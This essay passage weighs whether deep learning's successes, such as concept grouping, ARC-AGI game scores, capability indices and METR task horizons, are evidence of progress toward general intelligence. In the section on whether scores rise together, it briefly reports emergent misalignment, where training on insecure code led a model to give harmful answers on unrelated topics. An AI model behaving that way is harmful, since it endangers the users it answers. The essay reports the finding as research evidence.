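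Explanations of the inside of language models are partial. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far averages can account for what the models do. At each layer, a part called an attention head updates the representation of a word with a mixture of information from that word and the words before it:

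$$z=\sum_i p_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the information from word $i$, and $p_i$ is its share of the mixture, which depends on the context. The researchers replaced these mixtures with averages over a large body of text. Early in training, the replacement did not change the prediction error in three models with 160 million to 12 billion adjustable numbers. It began to change the error at about the time the models started to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and its effect grew from then on.

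In fully trained models, the averages still predicted how each word's typical representation changes from layer to layer, and did so better than word-pair counts. They therefore partly describe the changes between layers that the theory of word statistics could not explain. But the researchers measured the averages on the trained models, so the averages describe what the layers do without explaining how training produced this behaviour. They also leave out how a model responds to a particular context, which it must do to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

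Researchers can also partly explain why networks generalise to new data. They know that a flexible network biased towards simple solutions can do so, and they can prove this for a network that fits its training examples and compresses well. Simon and colleagues write that researchers still have to work out how training produces this bias in real networks, and they expect the answer to depend on particular properties of deep learning and of natural data.

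Transformers can learn many tasks from examples in a prompt. Wilson calls the range of these tasks unprecedented, and no accepted theory predicts how wide it should be. No one can yet say in advance which abilities a larger model will gain, or list the concepts that a large model has formed. Researchers can trace the steps from question to answer for some prompts, as they did for Dallas, but not yet for most.

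## What an unexplained success is evidence of

When researchers cannot say how a large network reached an answer, that shows a limit in their understanding. The philosopher Colin McGinn notes in *Ignorance, Error, and Mystery* that many crimes stay mysteries to everyone but the criminal. An unsolved burglary may be the work of a brilliant thief or of someone who found the back door open. An unexplained ability in a network may likewise have a deep cause or a shallow one. The second premise of the argument from grouping to AGI, that researchers cannot fully explain how networks form concepts, therefore favours neither side.

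People tend to see intelligence where they lack an explanation. Alan Turing described this in 1948, in a passage that Proudfoot (2020) discusses in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. Turing wrote that one person may consider a machine intelligent while another does not, because the second has "found out the rules of its behaviour". He thought people could also stop regarding what a brain does as thinking once they see how cause and effect produce it.

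Proudfoot concludes that, in Turing's view, intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, as some philosophers believe colour does. On that view, an observer's ignorance of how a system works does matter, and the judge in Turing's test has to be an average person, not an AI expert. But the definitions of AGI in this debate concern what a system can do. When Levy and Goldberg explained word2vec's training goal in 2014, their explanation didn't change the vectors or how well programs that used them worked.

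### "It is only statistics"

Some sceptics argue that a network only does statistics and so cannot be intelligent. This also draws a conclusion from ignorance. In most cases nobody knows what calculation a large model performs, and nobody knows what calculation general intelligence requires, so nobody can say that the first is not enough for the second.

Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), gives a more careful version of this argument. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of word prediction. Vannacci considers that principle enough to explain what LLMs do without mentioning intelligence. He writes that establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism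 cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

The operating principle describes what training rewards, but not how the trained network produces the rewarded output. Training to predict the next move produced Othello-GPT, which keeps track of the board, but the same goal could produce a network that only remembers common openings. Two such networks would differ in the steps they take to reach a prediction, and Vannacci accepts that complexity makes an LLM's steps hard to retrace. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* article with three others, says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful", in an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego.

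Vannacci's standard is also too strict, because it requires behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain. If neuroscientists one day explain every human sentence by the firing of neurons, nobody will conclude that people don't think. His standard also treats a gap in understanding as the mark of AGI, as the argument's second premise does in support of the opposite conclusion.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) compares AI programs to a stage magician's tricks. The tricks can become ever more convincing, but they will never be real magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. Feser thinks we already know that the same is true of AI programs, because they respond to the physical form of words and have no access to their meaning. He therefore rejects the idea that intelligence and imitation are rival hypotheses to weigh against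 the evidence.

The analogy works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't real magic, but people disagree about whether networks can grasp meaning. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals, so Feser needs to explain why brains can grasp meaning and networks cannot. He argues elsewhere that the human intellect is not wholly material, but readers who reject that view have little reason to accept his conclusion about machines. His argument also sets no limit on which tasks a machine could do, so people who define AGI by tasks could accept everything he writes about meaning and still expect AGI.

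### How much the grouping should change a belief

A success can be evidence even when its explanation is missing, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives its weight. Let $H$ be the claim that the training method behind the grouping will lead to AGI if people extend it far enough, and let $E$ be a result such as the grouping. Then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

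As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 training methods lead to AGI, so belief in $H$ starts at 30%. Suppose the grouping appears with 95% of those 300, or 285. Simple word counts also produce it, so suppose it appears with 90% of the other 700, or 630. Then 285 of the 915 methods that group concepts, or 31%, lead to AGI, so seeing the grouping raises belief in $H$ by about one percentage point.

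A harder result might appear with 60% of the methods that lead to AGI and 20% of those that do not. That makes 180 methods that lead to AGI and 140 that do not, so the belief rises to 180 out of 320, or 56%. Even if the method does lead to AGI, this result is less likely than the grouping, but it is much stronger evidence because seeing it would be surprising if the sceptic were right.

| Result | Chance if the method leads to AGI | Chance if it does not | Belief if the result appears | Belief if it fails to appear |
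|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping, given what word counts can do | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Grouping, as someone might have judged it in 2013 | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| A harder result | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

The middle row shows how an explanation can matter. In 2013 someone might reasonably have thought that a method with no future had only a 50% chance of lining up capitals with countries. The result would then have raised their belief that this method had a future from 31% to 45%. On learning that a table of word counts does the same, they should have gone back to 31%, because they had overestimated how hard the task was.

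The same rule applies to the lack of an explanation. The image network that memorised random labels had learned nothing general about frogs or trucks, but its 1.65 million parameters were no easier to interpret than those of a network trained on real labels. If networks that learn nothing general are about as hard to explain as networks that do, the lack of an explanation is about equally likely in both cases and hardly changes the belief.

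The last column supports part of the sceptics' practice. If networks had failed to group concepts at all, the belief would have dropped from 30% to 18%, a much larger change than the success produced. So sceptics can fairly give a failure on an easy task more weight than a success, but they must still give the success some weight. Anyone who treats a chatbot's slips as signs that it lacks understanding, as Feser does, must also count its correct answers as at least slight evidence that it understands.

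Small pieces of evidence can add up when they are independent. Ten independent results, each as weak as the grouping, would raise the belief from 30% to 42%. The results for capitals, months and days of the week are not independent, because someone who knows that word counts arrange the capitals already expects them to arrange the months.

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, sometimes because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. A result should change a belief substantially only if it would surprise someone who had carefully worked out what the sceptic's view implies.

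Followers of Karl Popper, including Deutsch, object to assigning such probabilities at all. Nobody has a collection of 1,000 training methods to count, so the 30% measures only how confident someone feels. The rule also covers only the hypotheses someone has thought of. If none of them is true, a person's beliefs may stay wrong forever, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains. Popperians would rather ask what a theory rules out and then try to make it happen.

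### Successes that a theory ruled out

The "stochastic parrot" theory holds that LLMs merely recombine patterns from their training data. Johnson notes that, if so, they must fail on truly new problems. One clear success on such a problem is therefore strong evidence against the theory, even if no one can explain the success.

An unexplained success is weaker evidence that deep learning leads to AGI than it is against the parrot theory, because it doesn't rule out other sceptical theories. Suppose someone gives 40% to the parrot theory, 30% to the view that the method leads to AGI, and 30% to another view on which the method falls short. If a success rules out the parrot theory and was equally likely on the other two views, each of them rises to 50%.

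The problem also has to be new. Early in 2026, researchers reported AI solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* quoted a paper according to which at least four such solutions, first announced as new, were already in the literature. Marcus and his co-authors add that some Erdős problems remained open because few people had worked on them. A system that only retrieves and recombines text could reproduce a proof already in print, so those four cases do not count against the parrot theory. But each proof has to be checked separately, and this explanation does not apply to a proof that nobody had found before.

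The theory must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Some sceptics hold that LLMs only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen. Another commenter on the same page objects that data with very many dimensions leaves so much room between examples that almost everything a network does with new input counts as extrapolation. In that technical sense, the sceptics' claim is false. If they mean something looser, they have to say in advance which of a model's answers would count as extrapolation.

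### Moved goals and advance tests

Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics retreat to new hypotheses after each success. Scott Alexander made a similar complaint about criticism of GPT-2 and its successors. The complaint is older than LLMs. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a mark of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then began to give it less weight. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and the result received little news coverage.

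Some of these retreats were justified. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which showed that championship chess does not require general intelligence. People who had thought it did were right to change their minds. But a critic who decides that a task was easy after a machine succeeds at it should also give up the theory that predicted the machine would fail.

A theory that someone has adjusted to fit a success may still be true, but the fit is weak evidence for it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some scientists and philosophers accepted hypotheses about unobservable things because they fitted the data, while critics objected that people could adjust a hypothesis to fit any amount of data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, philosophers still disagree about whether a successful prediction counts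 for more than an explanation after the fact. In AI there is a strong practical reason to prefer predictions, because people can stretch words such as "understanding" to suit almost any result.

Sceptics reply that applying a standard fixed in advance is different from moving the goal afterwards. Marcus points out in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that he wrote down his definition of AGI in May 2023, including the requirements that it be flexible, general and reliable. If he holds the models of 2026 to that definition, he is not moving the goal. He and his co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of moving it closer by weakening the earlier meaning of the term.

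A fixed definition helps, but "flexible" and "reliable" don't specify a task or a passing score, so two people could apply the definition to the same model and disagree. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. *Scientific American* asks how the experts would decide. Unless they choose their tests before they see the system, the losing side can accuse them of changing the standard.

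An example from Leiter Reports comes closer to a proper test. The statistician Gary Smith asks models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. According to one commenter, models draw the animal well but place the labels almost at random, because they have learned from text and lack experience of the world. Another commenter blames the way developers attach image systems to language models, and expects models to pass within one to three years. If better image systems alone fix the labels, the first explanation fails, unless its supporters then revise it to say that this task doesn't require experience.

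Pinker separates the question of whether people think the way deep-learning models do from the question of whether enlarging those models is the way to build better AI. Such arguments often mix the two. A critic who answers no to the first can accept a success that bears only on the second without changing their standard.

### The look-up table

Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines by what they do, as people judge one another. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough look-up table could give the right answer to any typed question. It would list every possible conversation with a suitable reply to each, but nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence must involve more than giving the right outputs.

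Maudlin also denies that it is biased to treat people and machines differently. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, what we know about how a system came to exist is part of the evidence about it. He would more readily infer intelligence from the behaviour of a silicon-based alien than from that of a machine, because the alien would presumably have evolved, as people did.

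This fits Bayes' rule. A person who passes a law exam can probably also follow a conversation and plan a trip, because few people without those abilities would pass. A model trained on a great deal of legal text might pass without being able to do either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman abilities in others. If so, the same score justifies fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person.

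The table is a much weaker reason to doubt any real machine. If only ten words would make sense at each point in a sentence, there would be $10^{20}$ possible twenty-word questions, and answering them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. A 200-word conversation would need $10^{200}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store either table, so it has to answer most new questions in some other way.

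Proudfoot records that Ned Block, who devised a famous version of the table, conceded that it is only logically possible. Turing's colleague Max Newman had raised the same difficulty in 1952. He said it would be easy to write a routine that found the best chess move by examining every variation, but that running it would take thousands of millions of years. The computer scientist Drew McDermott adds that even if such a table could exist, it might be equivalent to a very clever program.

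Maudlin answers that the table's size is "beside the point", because his claim was about the concept of intelligence. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, it is still an open question how large that system must be. He then says LLMs prove it can be fairly small. But that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to help decide. The table shows that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but leaves open how likely a machine of feasible size is to behave this way without being intelligent.

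Under Maudlin's own rule, the evidence also includes what researchers find inside a network, just as a shopper who suspects an apple is fake can cut it open. Newman understood Turing's test to forbid the judge from examining and criticising the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Researchers have found a working representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, but when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer about Dallas, they found a possibly memorised link as well as a step of reasoning.

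## Whether gains in one task spread to others

AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system more skilled at the task by training it on more data. That same year, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI had trained it on only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and it could do nothing except play Dota 2.

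### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights for how much each task matters, his formula is

$$I=\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{D}{P+E}$$

$D$ is how much the situations a system must handle differ from those it learned from. $P$ is the relevant knowledge it had at the start, including anything its designers built in, and $E$ is the experience it then needed.

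Suppose two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game. Both start with knowledge worth 20 units, but one needs 80 units of practice and the other needs 1,980. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 100 for the first learner and 2,000 for the second, so it rates the first as 20 times as intelligent on this task. Extra training data can therefore raise a system's skill while lowering its intelligence by this measure.

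Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because Chollet defines the quantities by the length of the shortest program that would do a job, and no general procedure can find that length. So he also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

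The puzzles are meant to limit the role of prior knowledge ($P$) and experience ($E$). They require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot succeed by remembering the answers to earlier ones.

### From 3% to 92.5%

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. People with no training could solve all its puzzles, but OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% that May. Among the 2025 models listed by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 8.6%. A public competition that year attracted 1,455 teams, and the winning program reached 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

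*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced puzzles on a page, which give the solver all the information at once, with turn-based games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

The score in these games depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The scoring rule at launch squared the ratio of human to machine actions, so an agent that took ten times as many actions as the human baseline got 1% for that level. This helps explain why the best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, though it may have been able to finish more than one level in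 200.

### One model with two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
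|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next during a game. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI's software condenses the history when it gets too long.

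TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other.

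Memory had already helped the older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because it tests every model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. For comparing models with people, the adapter is closer in one respect, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism, that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But the published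 difference between the harnesses is in memory, and letting a system remember its own reasoning doesn't give it hints about the game.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. This result is the best evidence so far that a system trained largely on text can handle new kinds of cases.

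The benchmark doesn't show that Astra beats people by Chollet's measure, because it counts only actions within a game, while his formula also counts what the system learned before the game began. Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read, and probably much practice at solving problems step by step. A person also starts with years of experience and whatever evolution provided, so the comparison isn't simple, but the number of moves covers only a small part of it.

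ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are a small sample of such skills. The games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, may get conflicting instructions from people who change their minds. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after Astra met it.

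Still, the results as a whole are hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning makes only narrow gains. Language models did poorly on the original ARC puzzles for about five years, on ARC-AGI-2 for sixteen months, and on ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months, if the adapter score counts. Each time, the designers had looked for tasks that people found easy and machines could not do. If they can no longer find such tasks, the gap they set out to measure will have mostly closed.

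### Whether scores rise together

A second way to test for general ability is to see whether models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that schoolchildren who do well in one subject tend to do well in the rest, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, general intelligence.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index in a way that assumes such a factor. It gives each model $m$ a single ability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and looks for the values that best fit the equation

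$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $s_b$ is how sharply scores on the test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has an index of 125.8, OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 has 142.3, GPT-5 has 150, and GPT-6 Astra has 167. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The equation would fit badly if each model were good at a different set of unrelated things. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues looked for the single combination of standard test scores that best accounted for the differences among language models. It captured about 80% of the variation, so the scores do seem to share a common factor.

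Newer language models are better at almost everything, but it is less clear why. One skill may help another, or developers may have worked on all the skills at once. Epoch's Greg Burnham raised both possibilities in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After removing the factor common to all the benchmark scores, he found that Anthropic's Claude models stood out for being relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This suggests that developers' choices affect which skills a model is best at.

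The only way to tell the two explanations apart is to train a model on one task and then test it on another. In emergent misalignment, training on insecure code led to harmful answers about unrelated subjects. This shows that a change in one area can spread to others, although the change in this case was not a gain.

The newest rankings show that Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, improved broadly but is stronger in some areas than others. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on an index of nine tests, with a score of 59. It was one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Carbon came first in only four of the nine tests. Opus 5.5 was better at programming, and several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot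 AI, were better at office work. But Carbon improved on Google's previous model, Argon, even in the areas where it did not lead.

### Ten abilities

An average can hide an ability that has not improved at all. The separate scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI make such gaps visible. Their 2025 paper gives these results, out of ten for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
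| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven abilities improved between the two models, which came out less than two and a half years apart. On-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to what ARC measures, rose from zero to seven points. But some of the overall increase required training on audio as well as text. GPT-4 scored zero for hearing because the tested model could not take in sound, while the later model scored six.

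The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A colleague who learns on Monday how the office files its invoices still knows it on Friday, but GPT-5's internal numbers do not change when someone uses it. It can carry information from one conversation to another only if software saves it and adds it to the later prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because developers use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. Astra's two ARC scores illustrate this. Preserved reasoning makes up for a lack of memory within a game, but neither harness changes the model, so Astra would have no more experience of the game the next day.

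The scores are a year old and do not cover Astra or Carbon. A newer test by Artificial Analysis suggests that memory retrieval, which includes recalling facts without inventing them, remains a weakness. The test's scale runs from −100 to +100, and wrong answers lower the score but declining to answer does not. Carbon had the best result, 54, according to Tom's Hardware. The same score could come from answering 77% of questions correctly and 23% incorrectly, or from answering 54% correctly and declining the rest.

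### How long a task, and how reliably

To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers its current tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

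Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a person, $T$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $T$ at 289 minutes and a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes, $\beta$ is about 0.58. On the same curve, the success rate reaches 95% only for tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability well, but it shows how misleading a headline figure of nearly five hours can be.

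The reason for the failures also matters. A model might have an 80% chance of success on every half-hour task, or it might always succeed on four fifths of them and never on the rest. Repeated attempts, with a good way to check them, would help in the first case, where the model makes occasional mistakes, but not in the second, where it lacks some abilities completely. A single horizon is not enough to tell whether a model has broad but unreliable abilities or reliable abilities with large gaps.

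Reliability is improving too. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon, so at that rate models would need a little over fourteen months to do at 80% reliability what Opus 4.5 could do at 50%. This assumes that the trend continues and that progress on tidy, automatically scored software tasks carries over to messier work.

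### Research agents whose results did not convince

Research is messier, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

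Building and running the experiments for a machine-learning paper used to require a trained engineer, so the agents' success at this is considerable. But they still lacked the judgement needed to produce an acceptable result. If a single general ability produced both skills, we would expect the agents' levels of skill in the two to be closer, as they usually are in human researchers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict this kind of unevenness when they describe AI as a strange intelligence.

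Two papers are a very small sample. The judges had also worked on the questions, so they were experts but may have been less open to an approach unlike their own. A stronger study would include many papers and have independent reviewers judge human and machine results without knowing which was which.

### General ability or general practice

Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, one version of Astra plays unfamiliar games, writes software and solves research-level mathematics, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, according to OpenAI. One training method, applied to one network, produced all these gains, so it is hard to describe them as separate narrow successes. A sceptic can still invoke the first-step fallacy and deny that they lead to general intelligence.

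Marcus and his co-authors explain such breadth differently. They argue that as the money at stake has grown, developers have increasingly trained models on the tests themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. A model trained this way for a hundred tests would look general because it would do well on all of them, but it might fail on the next one.

Hidden test questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. Chollet anticipated this in 2019 when he distinguished success in situations new to the system from success in situations also new to its developers. He regarded the latter as better evidence of generality. ARC-AGI-3 was new to everyone in March 2026, but by September developers had had its public games for more than five months.

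ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, an agent whose three makers reported a score of 100% on the public games in July, more than a month before Astra. Tycho wraps a language model in a system that writes a small program to simulate each game and tests the program against what has happened so far. ARC Prize did not verify the score, and the public games are not the hidden ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the success can come from a structure people design around a model for this type of problem.

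Changing a test can reveal whether models were tuned to it. The day before Carbon took the lead, Artificial Analysis revised its index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that Chinese open models dropped by tens of percent overnight. Their developers could have tuned them to the old tests, or the new tasks could be harder and the models weaker. Kimi's lead over Carbon in office work does not fit the view that Chinese models are good only at tests. To separate the explanations, someone would have to write secret tasks exactly as hard as the public ones and compare scores on the two sets.

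Marcus and his co-authors also say that current systems depend on people to formulate tasks and to evaluate and correct the work. This objection is strong in the research cases, where people gave the agents their questions and the agents could not tell that their answers were inadequate. It is weaker in the ARC games, where nobody told Astra the rules or the goal.

Each side needs the other's point to explain all of these results. Practice aimed at tests would not make Astra more efficient than people at games it had never seen unless that practice taught it something fairly general. But a fully general learner would not need anyone to preserve its reasoning between moves, and its skill at engineering experiments would better predict its skill at interpreting them than Astra's does.

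### How much of this comes from the grouping

In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), Yoon Kim measured almost directly how much word2vec's grouping helped with other tasks. He trained small networks on seven collections of sentences, with tasks such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Some networks started with random word vectors and learned better ones from the labelled sentences alone. Others used word2vec's vectors, which he left unchanged. On one collection of film reviews, accuracy was 76.1% with the random start and 81.0% with word2vec. Word2vec's vectors improved accuracy on all seven collections, by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

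So the grouping carries over to other tasks, as the Tuesday and Thursday argument implies. However, the benefit is modest. It also applies to new cases of a familiar kind, because Kim still trained each network on labelled examples of its task.

Results on ARC suggest that learning from text contributes much less, at least directly, to solving new kinds of problems. GPT-3 solved none of the original puzzles in 2020. Four years later GPT-4o, a much more capable model with surely richer representations, solved about 5%. An early version of o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024. OpenAI had used rewards to train it to work through long chains of reasoning, and had also trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. If richer groupings of concepts had been enough, scores should have risen much more as models grew larger before o3.

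A network can even do fairly well on these puzzles without learning any words. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He reports that it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The network does learn a vector for each puzzle, which helps it apply what it learned from one puzzle to another. The idea behind the grouping may therefore be useful even in networks that don't group words.

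Reward can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally, though. A network with random numbers would practically never write a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared language models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries:

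$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87$$

This evidence suggests that training by reward mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do after learning from text. But Yue and colleagues studied models that were much smaller than Astra and had much less training by reward. Longer training may add abilities that the original model lacked. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed.

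Text prediction also teaches a network much more than how to group concepts. Researchers could try to isolate the effect of grouping by taking copies of one language model from different stages of its training on text, giving each the same training by reward, and testing them on unfamiliar games. They would then need to check whether the quality of a copy's grouping predicts its game score better than its overall success at predicting text does.

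Astra's records of its games give a reason to doubt that grouping concepts would help gains in one task spread to others. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact, algebra-like notation, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the next several moves. When it could run code, it built small programs for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and a model of moving guards. These methods are closer to the hand-written symbols and rules of older AI than to the quick analogies that Bengio and colleagues expected from similar vectors. A network produced the symbols, and its vectors must have played some part in choosing them, but nobody has yet traced how.
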